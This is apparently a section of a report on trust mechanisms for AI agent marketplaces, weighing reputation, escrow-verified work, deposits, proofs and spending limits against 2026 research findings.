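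A seller's reputation seems to add most to the price when the buyer has only the seller's word for the quality. *Reputation and institutional certification as complementary trust mechanisms* (2026) compares items in one online market that sellers graded themselves for free with items that an outside institution graded for a fee. Sellers with better reputations charged more for items they had graded themselves. For items with an outside grade, they charged slightly less, which the researchers find hard to explain. Reputation also made buyers more willing to pay more than the market price.

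### Counting only proven work

A rating service can combine the two approaches by counting only jobs with evidence behind them. eBay moved in this direction in 2016, when it redesigned its badge for top sellers by removing most customer reports from the criteria and adding direct measures of what sellers do, such as shipping quickly (Hui, Jin and Liu, *Designing Quality Certificates*). According to the American Marketing Association's *When a trust badge changes what sellers do* (2026), eBay thought the old badge was unfair because customer reviews could reflect problems outside a seller's control.

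Basing the badge on what sellers do is fairer to them, but it gives buyers less information about the result. A customer still cares that a parcel is late even when the courier is at fault.

A reputation service for AI agents could credit an agent with a job only if an escrow contract held the payment and the work passed an agreed test. The service would have to record each job when the money enters escrow. If sellers could choose which jobs to submit, they would leave out the failures, and an agent that succeeded in 50 of 100 jobs could present a perfect record.

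A principal could still hire its own agent, though the agent would have to do real work to pass the test. Suppose each $1 job costs 5 cents in marketplace fees and 10 cents in computing. The principal gets the dollar back, so 500 successful jobs cost $75.

Those 500 jobs would be real evidence of what the agent can do, since it passed 500 tests. But the principal chose the tasks and could have made them all easy. A marketplace could assign some tasks at random to prevent this. Two principals could also hire each other's agents and agree on weak tests, or a seller could secretly refund a real buyer for accepting poor work. An evaluator that takes bribes would make these schemes easier.

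Proven work does not stop exit fraud either. A marketplace can limit the damage by capping the total an agent can receive before buyers check its work at what its record would cost to fake. In the example, the 500 jobs cost $75, so the cap across all the agent's open jobs should be $75. Stone's SwarmScore allows much more, since 50 sales and 100 browser tasks can be enough for a $750 advance on a single job.

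Such a strict limit makes a good record less useful. An honest agent would still need escrow for nearly all of a $1,000 job, though its record would help it get hired.

### Six bases of trust, tested against 2026

Hu and Rong (2025), in *Inter-Agent Trust Models*, compare six things that can give one agent a reason to trust another:

| Basis | What the buyer relies on | Main weaknesses, according to Hu and Rong |
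|---|---|---|
| Brief | A signed credential, such as an audit certificate | The issuer may be careless, and the agent may change afterwards |
| Claim | The agent's description of itself | Nobody has verified it |
| Proof | Signatures, attestations or proofs of computation | It can be expensive and covers only what the parties specified |
| Stake | A deposit that the agent can lose | Someone has to detect misconduct, and rich agents have an advantage |
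| Reputation | Reports from past customers | Raters may be fake, and newcomers have no record |
| Constraint | Limits on what the agent can do | The agent may become less useful or escape the limits |

They conclude that none is enough alone and recommend stricter requirements as the possible harm grows. At the lowest of their four levels, agents that only read public information can rely on descriptions and credentials. Small, reversible payments need signed instructions, receipts, small deposits and minimal reputation thresholds. Serious transactions need proofs or several independent validators, with a deposit or insurance that matches the worst loss. Life-critical work needs all of these plus human oversight. Reputation may help rank agents for serious work but must never replace proof.

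Hu and Rong's paper compares designs and reports no experiments, so the 2026 measurements are a useful test of it. Xiong and colleagues found that ERC-8004 scores can be manipulated cheaply, which supports the paper's warning about reputation. The finding also counts against the paper's advice to use a minimal reputation threshold for small payments, because an agent could pass the threshold for a few cents unless it counted only proven work.

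Using reputation only for ranking may not be much safer. Agents in the Magentic Marketplace simulation usually took the first offer they received. If agents also usually choose the top option in a ranked list, whoever manipulates the ranking will get most of the business, even though no rule excludes anyone else.

The case for proof is more mixed. Proofs of computation have become much cheaper, but proving a 1,000-token job with Sable would still double the cost of a typical one-cent purchase. Hu and Rong rate proof as a strong defence against AI models' factual errors, but that holds only if the proof covers a test of the facts. They recognise a related limit, which is that an agent can prove it correctly followed a harmful policy.

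Deposits depend on proof or an evaluator to establish misconduct, and the part of ERC-8004 meant to provide such checks had no working deployment by mid-May 2026. Stakes reduced counterfeiting in Lei and colleagues' simulated market, but buyers there learned each product's true quality after the sale, whereas the buyer of a legal summary often won't learn how good it is.

Many resold models failed Zhang, Jiang and colleagues' fingerprint test, which supports the distrust of agents' own claims. Constraints look like the most dependable of the six, because they don't require anyone to recognise bad work. A $100 spending limit won't stop an agent from wasting the $100, but it caps the loss at that amount whether the seller is dishonest, the buyer's agent is gullible or the score is fake.

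Hu and Rong's levels set requirements according to the harm a single action could do, which leaves a gap in a market of tiny payments. A seller that cheats 100,000 buyers of one cent each takes $1,000, yet every sale looks harmless enough for the weakest checks. A marketplace would have to base the requirements on the total that each seller, and each principal behind several sellers, could take before anyone noticed.
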